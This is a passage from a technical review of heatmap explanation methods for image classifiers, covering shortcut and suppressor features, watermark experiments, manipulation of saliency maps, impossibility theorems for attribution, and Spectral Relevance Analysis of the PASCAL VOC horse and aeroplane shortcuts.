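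Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity. In a simulated example, they compared ideal heatmaps with heatmaps of pure noise. For a shortcut model, the ideal heatmap highlighted the shortcut's position in every image that contained the shortcut or belonged to its class. The measure meant for unknown shortcuts gave nearly the same score to the ideal heatmaps (0.991) and the noise (0.996).

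Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones, and held back 30 of each for testing. On pictures of simple shapes, the second classifier classified 80% of heatmaps correctly when the signal was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It could often identify a shortcut model even from the heatmap of an image without the signal, if the image belonged to the class that normally had it.

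The maps therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people tend to miss. But the second classifier learned from labelled examples of the shortcut it had to detect, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples.

### Features that help without being informative

A model can have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, give a minimal example. Let y be the label and d a disturbance, such as the lighting in a room. One pixel records both and another records only the disturbance:

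- x1 = y + d
- x2 = d
- f = x1 − x2 = y

The model f is always right. A model that had only x2 would do no better than chance, but without x2, f could not correct x1 for the lighting. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a *suppressor*.

If y = 1 and d = 3, the pixels are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. The gradient is (1, −1). Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline, and LRP-0 all give (4, −3). Setting x2 to 0 changes the score from 1 to 4, so a deletion test also detects x2. All these results are right about the model, which uses x2 to compute the score, but they mislead anyone who takes a large attribution to mean that the pixel differs between the classes.

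Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that the usual purposes of heatmaps, such as finding faults in data or making scientific discoveries, require every highlighted feature to have a statistical link to the label. The gradient, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, Integrated Gradients, LIME and common versions of SHAP can all highlight features without such a link. In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP all gave importance to suppressors, which have no statistical link to the label.

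A suppressor can even come out on top. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best linear classifier when the noise in the two features is only partly shared:

weight of x2 / weight of x1 = −c × s1 / s2

Here c is the correlation between the two noises, and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. If c is 0.9 and s1 is twice s2, the suppressor's weight is 1.8 times as large as the informative feature's, so a gradient map ranks the suppressor first.

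One alternative, the *activation pattern*, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across a dataset:

score of feature i = covariance of xᵢ and f / variance of f

If the lighting is independent of the label, this gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. The same weights would get a different pattern on other data, so the model and one image are not enough to compute it.

Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Part of the difficulty is that the score depends on x2 but not on the lighting in the room, which also affects x2. Editing x2 in the image file while leaving x1 alone changes the score, but turning up the light raises both pixels by the same amount, so the score stays at 1.

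*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast. Shapley values computed from such data give the large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

Looking at one feature at a time avoids this mistake but misses combinations. Suppose the label is the product of two features, each 1 or −1 at random. Neither feature alone is related to the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe give this example with the values 0 and 1, but it fails with those values because each feature is then informative by itself.

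### A watermark on cats and dogs

A watermark in training images can be a shortcut or a suppressor, depending on how it relates to the labels. *Feature salience* (Clark and colleagues, 2026) tests whether heatmaps reflect the difference. The best-known success of LRP, the discovery of a photographer's watermark on horse pictures, prompted the question. A highlighted watermark is good evidence of a shortcut only if the map would look different for a model that hadn't learned one.

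They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, a pale translucent logo appears near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appears on half of the pictures of each animal. The third version has no logo. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

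The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks drop from 0.92 to 0.79 when the mark no longer goes with dogs, so they rely on it. The balanced networks do equally well on all three test sets.

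Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test picture, one with the mark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. They dropped the signs of the scores and calculated:

relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

If the maps reflected what the networks had learned about the label, this number would be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. The first three columns of numbers below are for cat pictures with the mark. Dog pictures gave slightly lower values.

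| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without the mark | Variation explained by the mark's presence | Variation explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
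| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |

Without the watermark, the same area had a relative importance between 0.97 and 1.24. Adding the watermark raised it in all three kinds of network, and an edge detector gave a similar value of 1.79. The highest values came from the networks that had never seen the watermark in training, so a developer who took a bright watermark in the heatmap as a sign of a shortcut would suspect those networks most. Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture gave similar results.

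Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience (how strongly a structure stands out in the test image) and only slightly reflect what the network has learned.

### Reversed colours and a brightness shortcut

They also repeated the experiment on the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The new networks were about as accurate as before. But the epsilon rule and GradientSHAP now gave the marked area less importance than the same area without the mark, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution still gave the marked area more importance, and so did the LRP rule with α = 2, at least for some of the networks.

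The baseline probably explains much of this. GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros, and the epsilon rule, which is closely related to gradient times input, also tends to favour pixels stored as large numbers. Zero normally means black but means white after the reversal, so a pale logo is far from zero before the reversal and close to it afterwards.

The same effect occurs in the two-pixel network. If brightness runs from 0 to 2, x1 = 2 is a white pixel. Its Shapley value is 0.5 with a black baseline and 0 with a white one, because it then equals its baseline. The Shapley value of x2 changes from 1.5 to −2, because this image scores 2, an all-white image scores 4, and only x2 differs between them.

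Both maps are correct for their baselines, so the reversal doesn't prove that the methods ignore the network. It is still a serious problem for users, because the same logo can look important or unimportant depending on how a program stores white. The natural baseline for testing whether the logo matters is the same picture without it.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues used lightness as the shortcut. They stored 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version dropped from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, which shows that they relied heavily on lightness.

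A network that has learned that dark means animal and bright means vehicle uses both darkness and brightness as evidence. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures when the network had learned the shortcut, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise. This may be because deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel values.

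### How far the conclusion holds

The 2% to 3% in the watermark table understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it over pictures with and without the mark together, so the large difference between those two groups counts as variation that training doesn't explain. For marked cat pictures alone, a rough calculation from their published averages and standard errors shows that whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients, 16% for the epsilon rule and 19% for the rule with α = 2.

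That is still too little to diagnose a network from one map. Using a picture's relative importance to guess whether the networks were confounded or balanced would give the right answer only about two-thirds of the time, even with the best cut-off.

Dropping the signs may have hidden another part of the difference. In the suppressor example, the scores 4 and −3 add up to 1, but without signs the suppressor accounts for 3 of the 7 points. A balanced network that cancels the logo could likewise have large positive and negative scores in the marked area that add up to almost zero. In a confounded network, the logo should count clearly towards "dog". Clark and colleagues dropped the signs to measure importance for either class, so their figures can't distinguish these two cases. The result applies most directly to people who look at unsigned maps.

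The networks trained without the mark are weaker evidence for the salience explanation, because the mark affects their answers. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures and to 0.85 on confounded ones. Half of the pictures in each test set carry the mark, so the two falls should be about equal if the mark only hid part of the scene. The larger fall on confounded pictures suggests that the mark tends to push these networks towards "cat", in which case a faithful map could highlight it. Counting how often the mark changes a network's answer, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show how strong this effect is. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks doesn't have this problem, since both were trained on pictures with the mark.

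The study appears to have no published reply so far, but Clark and colleagues address two objections. The first is that they used default settings. They answer that the horse study used the same LRP values, and that tuning usually requires outlines of the correct image regions, which real users don't have. A method tuned to highlight what people expect would also be poor at finding anything unexpected. These points justify the test as a guide to ordinary practice. But the study covers only two LRP rules and omits the gamma rule, which did much better than the epsilon rule in deletion tests on a vision transformer.

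The second objection is that they tested only one kind of network, with three convolutional layers. They reply that earlier shortcut studies used similar networks, and that without a theory of when the maps work, good results on another design would give users little guidance. Kuturin and colleagues' results support the objection, because most of the same maps failed on one version of their detector and passed on another. Results from one type of network can refute the claim that a highlighted watermark always reveals a shortcut, but they can't show how often the maps mislead on larger models.

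Clark and colleagues also concede that training had some effect on the maps, and that the maps may sometimes have given the animals as much importance as the logo. A developer who sees a highlighted watermark can investigate how the network uses it without another heatmap, by counting how often the mark appears in each class and then adding it to test pictures or removing it. If the mark is much more common on dogs and adding it makes the network label cats as dogs, the network has learned a shortcut. If the mark is equally common in both classes, it may be a suppressor, and retraining the network to ignore it could make the predictions worse.

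## How the map and the prediction can come apart

Clark and colleagues' heatmaps changed when they reversed the pixel values, but they had also trained new networks on the reversed images. A simpler change of encoding alters some heatmaps without changing the network's output for any image.

### The same network with shifted pixels

For a single pixel at x = 1, the function f(x) = 2x has an output of 2 and a gradient of 2, so gradient times input is 1 × 2 = 2. If the pixel is instead stored as u = x − 1, its value becomes u = 0, and adding a bias of 2 keeps the function's output the same, so f = 2u + 2. The gradient is also still 2, but gradient times input is now 0 × 2 = 0.

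In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel of the input to a network that reads MNIST digits. They adjusted the first layer's biases so that every hidden unit and every output stayed the same. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same maps, but gradient times input, basic LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. They argue that a reliable method's map should stay the same under any input change that does not affect the model, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

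It is debatable whether this is a defect, because the shift changes which pixel value a baseline of 0 stands for. In the new encoding, u = 0 stands for x = 1, so Integrated Gradients compares the pixel with itself and gives 0. If the baseline is shifted too, to u = −1, the attribution is 2 again. Kindermans and colleagues found the same on MNIST when they used the darkest value in the data as the baseline. As with the reversed colours, both Integrated Gradients maps are correct for their baselines.

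Gradient times input and LRP-0 are harder to defend, because neither formula lets the user choose a baseline. Many image programs subtract the average colour from each photograph, so zero represents a mid-grey, and the user can't compare with black instead. LRP's bounded-pixel rule avoids the problem if the program also shifts the rule's lowest and highest pixel values by the same amount, because the shift cancels out.

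The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues calculated one that made the map for a digit show a hand-drawn cat. The cat appeared with gradient times input, LRP and both baselines for Integrated Gradients, but not with PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference points from how the data vary. Here too, shifting the baseline by the same pattern would remove the cat from the Integrated Gradients map. The trick works only if someone controls the preprocessing and leaves the baseline unchanged, which is a good reason to document both.

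### Small changes to the image

Someone who controls only the image can also change the map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, searching for changes that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In one photograph, the highlight moved from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". The plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were all vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

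After random changes of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the maps mostly kept their overall shape. The exact set of top pixels is therefore unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive the reader.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose the new heatmap in advance. For example, they could give a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. PatternAttribution, which had withstood the constant shifts, failed this test.

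LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers did too. Sixt and colleagues had found that maps made with this rule hardly depend on a network's upper layers. A small change to the image can still alter the maps, because they depend on how the lower layers respond to it.

### Why the score stays still while the map moves

Images with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along this surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface curves. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the mismatch between heatmap and prediction to this curvature.

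In the two-pixel network, the contour for a score of 2 runs along x2 = 1 as long as x1 is at least 1. At (1, 1) it bends and continues along x1 + x2 = 2. Two almost identical images on either side of the bend have very different gradients:

| Image | Score | Gradient | Gradient with softened ReLU | Occlusion to black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | (0.38, 1.38) | (1, 2) |
| (0.99, 1.01) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.39, 1.38) | (0.99, 2) |

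In a large network, every ReLU unit can add bends of this kind. Ghorbani and colleagues also blame the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a unit's weighted sum if they all push the sum in the same direction. People use the same effect to fool a network into giving a wrong answer, but attacks on the map and attacks on the answer need not interfere with each other. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changed the map fastest was roughly at right angles to the one that changed the score fastest.

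Smoothing limits the damage. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU, when computing the map, with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

A large β gives almost exactly ReLU, and a small one rounds off its corner. For a network with softplus units, they prove a limit on how far the gradient, scaled to length 1, can turn:

change in the map ≤ β × C × distance travelled along the contour

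C is a constant that depends on the weights. The softened column in the table uses β = 1, close to the value they recommend, and the two maps are nearly the same. In their experiments, lowering β restored the original maps for all six methods. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but takes many times as much computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but with less success.

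The drawback, as with SmoothGrad, is that the map describes a softened copy of the network. For the original image, (2, 1), the map is (0.22, 1.68) instead of (0, 2).

Other researchers try to make the network itself smoother. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines smoothing inside the network with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the image, to certify how robust a map is at each pixel.

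Ghorbani and colleagues defend the attribution methods. They argue that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity both before and after the change, and that the two maps differ because the network is fragile. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the opposite view, arguing that if the questions a map is meant to answer determined the map, a change that left the answers the same would also leave the map the same.

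Judging by the table, this depends on the question. Raising x1 by 0.005 has no effect on the first image's score but raises the second's, so the gradients should differ. But turning x1 black lowers both scores by about 1, so someone who reads the gradient as a measure of reliance would wrongly conclude that the network had started to rely on x1. Occlusion is steadier here, though perturbation methods in general are not immune to attack. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) cites attacks on LIME and SHAP, and manipulates explanation maps for CLIP without changing its predictions.

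### Networks that predict alike

A developer can also train a network to give misleading maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this for LRP, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the maps were misleading across the whole validation set, not just for a few chosen images. Grad-CAM was affected even though it had passed the randomisation tests. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a reason this is possible. Data constrain a network's behaviour only on images like those in the data, so its gradients in directions that lead away from such images can take almost any value. An auditor who receives only a finished network and its heatmaps should therefore not treat the maps as proof that the network doesn't use some feature.

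The map and the prediction can diverge without anyone intending it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete (ranking every feature) all at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run may produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of these models, unless it ranks the two features as tied.

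Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% showed this instability. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduces it to below 1% of comparisons, but the average describes a typical model, not the one in use. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that models with equivalent predictions can get different attributions if they belong to different families, such as decision trees and linear models.

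Both papers deal with attribution in general, not with pixel maps. But neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so retrained image networks may well differ in the same way. A heatmap of one network can differ from another's without being wrong, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about the data or about every network trained on that data.

### One score, several behaviours

The reverse problem is that networks with the same heatmap can behave differently. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this under three main assumptions:

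- The method is complete, relative to one baseline or to the average over several.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in any given way near the image and are made of straight pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

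The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region that the user is asking about.

The idea of the proof needs only one pixel. With one pixel, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(baseline), which says nothing about the slope at x. Here are five functions at x = 2 with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Slope at x = 2 | Any complete method | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
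| x up to 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5x − 4 up to 1, then 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first three functions all get an attribution of 1, yet slightly brightening the pixel raises the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The second, fourth and fifth are identical near x = 2 but get attributions of 1, 0 and 5. Linearity extends the argument to whole images, because a network can add up one such function per pixel.

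Here, "no better than random guessing" refers to the sum of the user's success rates on two functions. Suppose the user sees an attribution of 1 and answers "brightening raises the score" with probability p, and "brightening lowers it" otherwise. The answer is right with probability p for the first function and 1 − p for the third. These add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin without looking at the map. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the worst-case success rates for any two local behaviours never add up to more than 1.

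This limits what a map can guarantee across all the models in the class. Some maps of trained networks may still do better than a coin toss, since training may rarely produce the functions that cause the problem. To check this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

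On images, all the methods were close to chance. That result is less informative because the experiment tested individual pixels. Changing one pixel usually has a tiny effect, and people generally look at regions of a heatmap rather than single pixels.

### Which methods the theorem covers

Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to correctly answer questions about small enough changes, but this guarantee doesn't cover larger ones.

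They don't discuss LRP, but its rules can be checked against the assumptions. LRP-0 is not complete in a network with biases, because the biases take part of the score. The benefit, shown in the last column of the table, is that the sign of its attribution always matches the slope, as with gradient times input. In a network without biases, LRP-0 is complete with a black baseline, but the class of models is then not rich enough to meet the assumptions. Doubling every pixel in such a network doubles the score, so a function of one pixel has to be a straight line from zero to the pixel's value in the image, and its slope can be read from the attribution.

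The LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 is not linear. For f = x1 − x2 at (2, 1), it gives the whole score of 1 to x1, but it would give x1 a score of 2 if the function were x1 alone. The one-pixel argument still applies to this rule, because any rule that passes the full score on to the pixels must give all of it to the pixel in a one-pixel image, whatever the slope.

### Ways around the result

One response is to restrict the models. For a linear model, all the usual methods recover the behaviour exactly. Limiting how steeply a model's output can change is not enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still holds when the slopes are gentle.

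In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the rule that an unused feature gets zero, its maps for smooth models must resemble the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The possible difference between the two grows with the number of features and the model's curvature, so the resemblance may be loose for a network that takes photographs as input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider these requirements too restrictive and keep only linearity.

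Their construction starts with simple models that output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. After choosing an attribution for each of these box models, they approximate the real model by a sum of many small boxes and add up the attributions. With their simplest choice for two features, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other takes every possible value.

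For the two-pixel network, with brightness from 0 to 2, this gives 2 for x1 and 1.75 for x2, whereas most of the earlier methods rank x2 first. The new map measures how high the score tends to be when a pixel has this value, and much of that measurement comes from images unlike the one being explained. Other choices for the boxes lead to other methods, including several existing ones. The construction makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which one is right. The underlying problem also remains, because models with the same average output can have opposite slopes at the image.

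*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of features instead. It proves that one score per feature can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that group scores can succeed. Group scores suit images because a single pixel rarely means anything by itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing it directly on the model. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, any sizeable effect must extend over a range of pixel values, so enough random trials will detect it. For ten pixels under a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which rules out this kind of guarantee for a whole photograph.

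A narrower question is much cheaper: checking whether one particular watermark changes the answer for a given picture takes only two forward passes.

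## Clustering heatmaps across a dataset

Testing whether a watermark changes a model's answer is easy, but someone has to suspect the watermark first. Researchers look for features worth testing by pooling heatmaps, which means averaging, clustering or otherwise analysing the maps of many images together.

### Why researchers pool heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow. PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object, has 9,963 images, so a single classifier can produce almost 200,000 maps, one for each image and kind of object. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that people can't inspect enough images, models and settings by eye to confirm a pattern. Inspection by eye also makes it easy for researchers to pick out striking examples, whether or not they mean to. Leavitt and Morcos compare it to a Rorschach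 test, in which people read their own expectations into an inkblot.

Few researchers test what they see in a heatmap with an experiment. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 heatmap-based claims from papers on game-playing networks, and only three came with further experimental evidence. A review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), cites a study in which AI experts stopped looking for more bugs after seeing an apparent problem in a few maps. Someone who stops there can't tell whether the problem affects the whole dataset.

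Pooling also provides information that no single map contains. A single map of a horse may highlight the bottom left corner because of noise or something peculiar to that photograph. If fifty maps highlight the same corner, the model is probably treating those photographs in the same way, and the corner is worth examining.

Another way to study a model as a whole is to measure its response to a chosen feature, such as stripes. Fraunhofer HHI, which helped develop Spectral Relevance Analysis, points out on its page about the method that such measurements only work for features someone has thought of in advance. Clustering heatmaps doesn't require choosing features beforehand.

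### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups, on the assumption that a model produces similar maps when it uses the same feature in the same way. The steps are:

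- Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
- Shrink all the maps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.
- Link each map to its k most similar maps, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps.
- Record the links in a square table W, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.
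- Compute the Laplacian, L = D − W, where D has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- Find the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest and look for a large jump.
- Sort the maps into clusters and inspect the images and maps in each.

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some list of values v, one value per map and not all zero, satisfies L × v = λ × v. The list is called an eigenvector. If its squared values add up to 1, then:

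λ = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², added up over all linked pairs of maps

A small eigenvalue therefore means that linked maps have nearly equal values in the list. If the eigenvalue is exactly 0, every linked pair has the same value, so the values can differ only between groups with no links between them. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of such groups.

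SpRAy is still in use. Delzer and Bender (2026) used it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* to mark which images contain a shortcut, because many methods for repairing a model need such labels. With SpRAy, a person can label a whole cluster at once instead of every image in it. Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling each image by hand.

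### Five maps worked through

When x1 is larger than x2, the two-pixel network's score is 2 × x2, and LRP-0 gives all of it to x2. Otherwise the score is x1 + x2, and each pixel receives its own value. Here are five images and their LRP-0 maps:

| Image | x1 | x2 | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| B | 1.7 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| C | 1.1 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9, 1) |
| E | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8, 1) |

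With so few maps, it is simpler to link every pair less than 0.5 apart than to count nearest neighbours. This links A, B and C to one another, and D to E. The Laplacian is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

No link joins the two groups, so each block of L has its own eigenvalues: 0, 3 and 3 for A, B and C, and 0 and 2 for D and E. Multiplying L by the list (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) gives (0, 0, 0, 2, −2), which is twice the original list, so 2 is an eigenvalue.

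The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The two zeros and the jump after them indicate two groups, one for each way of computing the score. The eigenvectors for the zeros, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), identify the members of each group. They give A, B and C the coordinates (1, 0), and D and E the coordinates (0, 1), which a simple clustering program can separate.

Real maps seldom fall into completely separate groups. If we add one link between C and D, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the largest jump, called the *eigengap*, still comes after the second value. If the groups overlap more, this gap can disappear. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with four bell-shaped groups of numbers whose centres are 2 apart. When each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4 there is still a clear gap after the fourth value,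 but at 0.8 there isn't.

For their image analyses, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry of L by the square root of the product of the two maps' link counts. This let them compare classes with different numbers of images. For the five maps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the largest gap is still between the second and third.

### The copyright tag on horse photographs

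Researchers first found the horse shortcut without clustering. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared two models on the PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and computes its score from them. The other was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet.

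The two models recognised horses almost equally well. Their average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. But in the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while for some photographs nearly all the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and those photographs came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

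Lapuschkin and colleagues later ran SpRAy on the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. The eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth values, and clustering produced four groups:

- maps with relevance on the horse and rider
- maps with relevance on a tag, in portrait-format pictures
- maps with relevance on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding
- maps with relevance on a tag, in landscape-format pictures

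They write that SpRAy produces this summary without human interaction. The sorting is automatic, but a person still has to work out what the members of a cluster have in common. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to ViRelAy, a program for exploring such results, goes through the same case. The automatic clusters reveal little there, so the analyst looks for small, separate groups in a t-SNE plot, which places similar heatmaps close together in two dimensions. The copyright notices aren't obvious in the first photograph from such a group. The analyst notices them only after viewing several photographs together, and then sees that the heatmaps show relevance on them. Several of the small groups have their own version of the notice, which may be another reason why the tag takes up more than one cluster.

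Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction was practically unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the network did about equally well on both.

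The edits are much better evidence than the clusters because they test the classifier without relying on a heatmap. This matters because, in Clark and colleagues' controlled experiments, heatmaps highlighted a watermark even for networks that had never seen it in training.

The evidence about hurdles is weaker. Both models detected a larger share of the horses when the picture contained hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that only the Fisher vector classifier uses the hurdles, because the network's heatmaps put relevance on the jumping horse and the rider's knees. They may be right, but this conclusion rests on the heatmaps. Editing the hurdles out of the pictures would test it directly.

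Comparing the two models' performance class by class would not have revealed the tag. The classes with the largest differences included birds, dogs and sheep, which the network recognised far better. The differences were much smaller for horses, boats and aeroplanes, the three classes in which SpRAy found suspicious clusters.

### The padding around aeroplanes

This network, too, had a shortcut, which came from the way its input pictures were padded. It accepted only square pictures, so the preprocessing program filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Landscape photographs therefore had a band of streaks at the top and bottom, or plain blue bands if they showed an aeroplane in a clear sky.

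In the SpRAy analysis, the network's aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps between their eigenvalues, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

To test whether the network really used the borders, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways and recorded the change in the "aeroplane" score. For photographs of aeroplanes, all five lowered the average score:

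- Random noise in the borders lowered it most.
- Plain borders in a random colour lowered it less than noise did.
- Plain sky-blue borders lowered it least.
- Mirroring the picture at its edges, which can repeat clouds and other structure, also lowered it.
- So did cropping the picture to a square, which removes the original edges and enlarges the centre.

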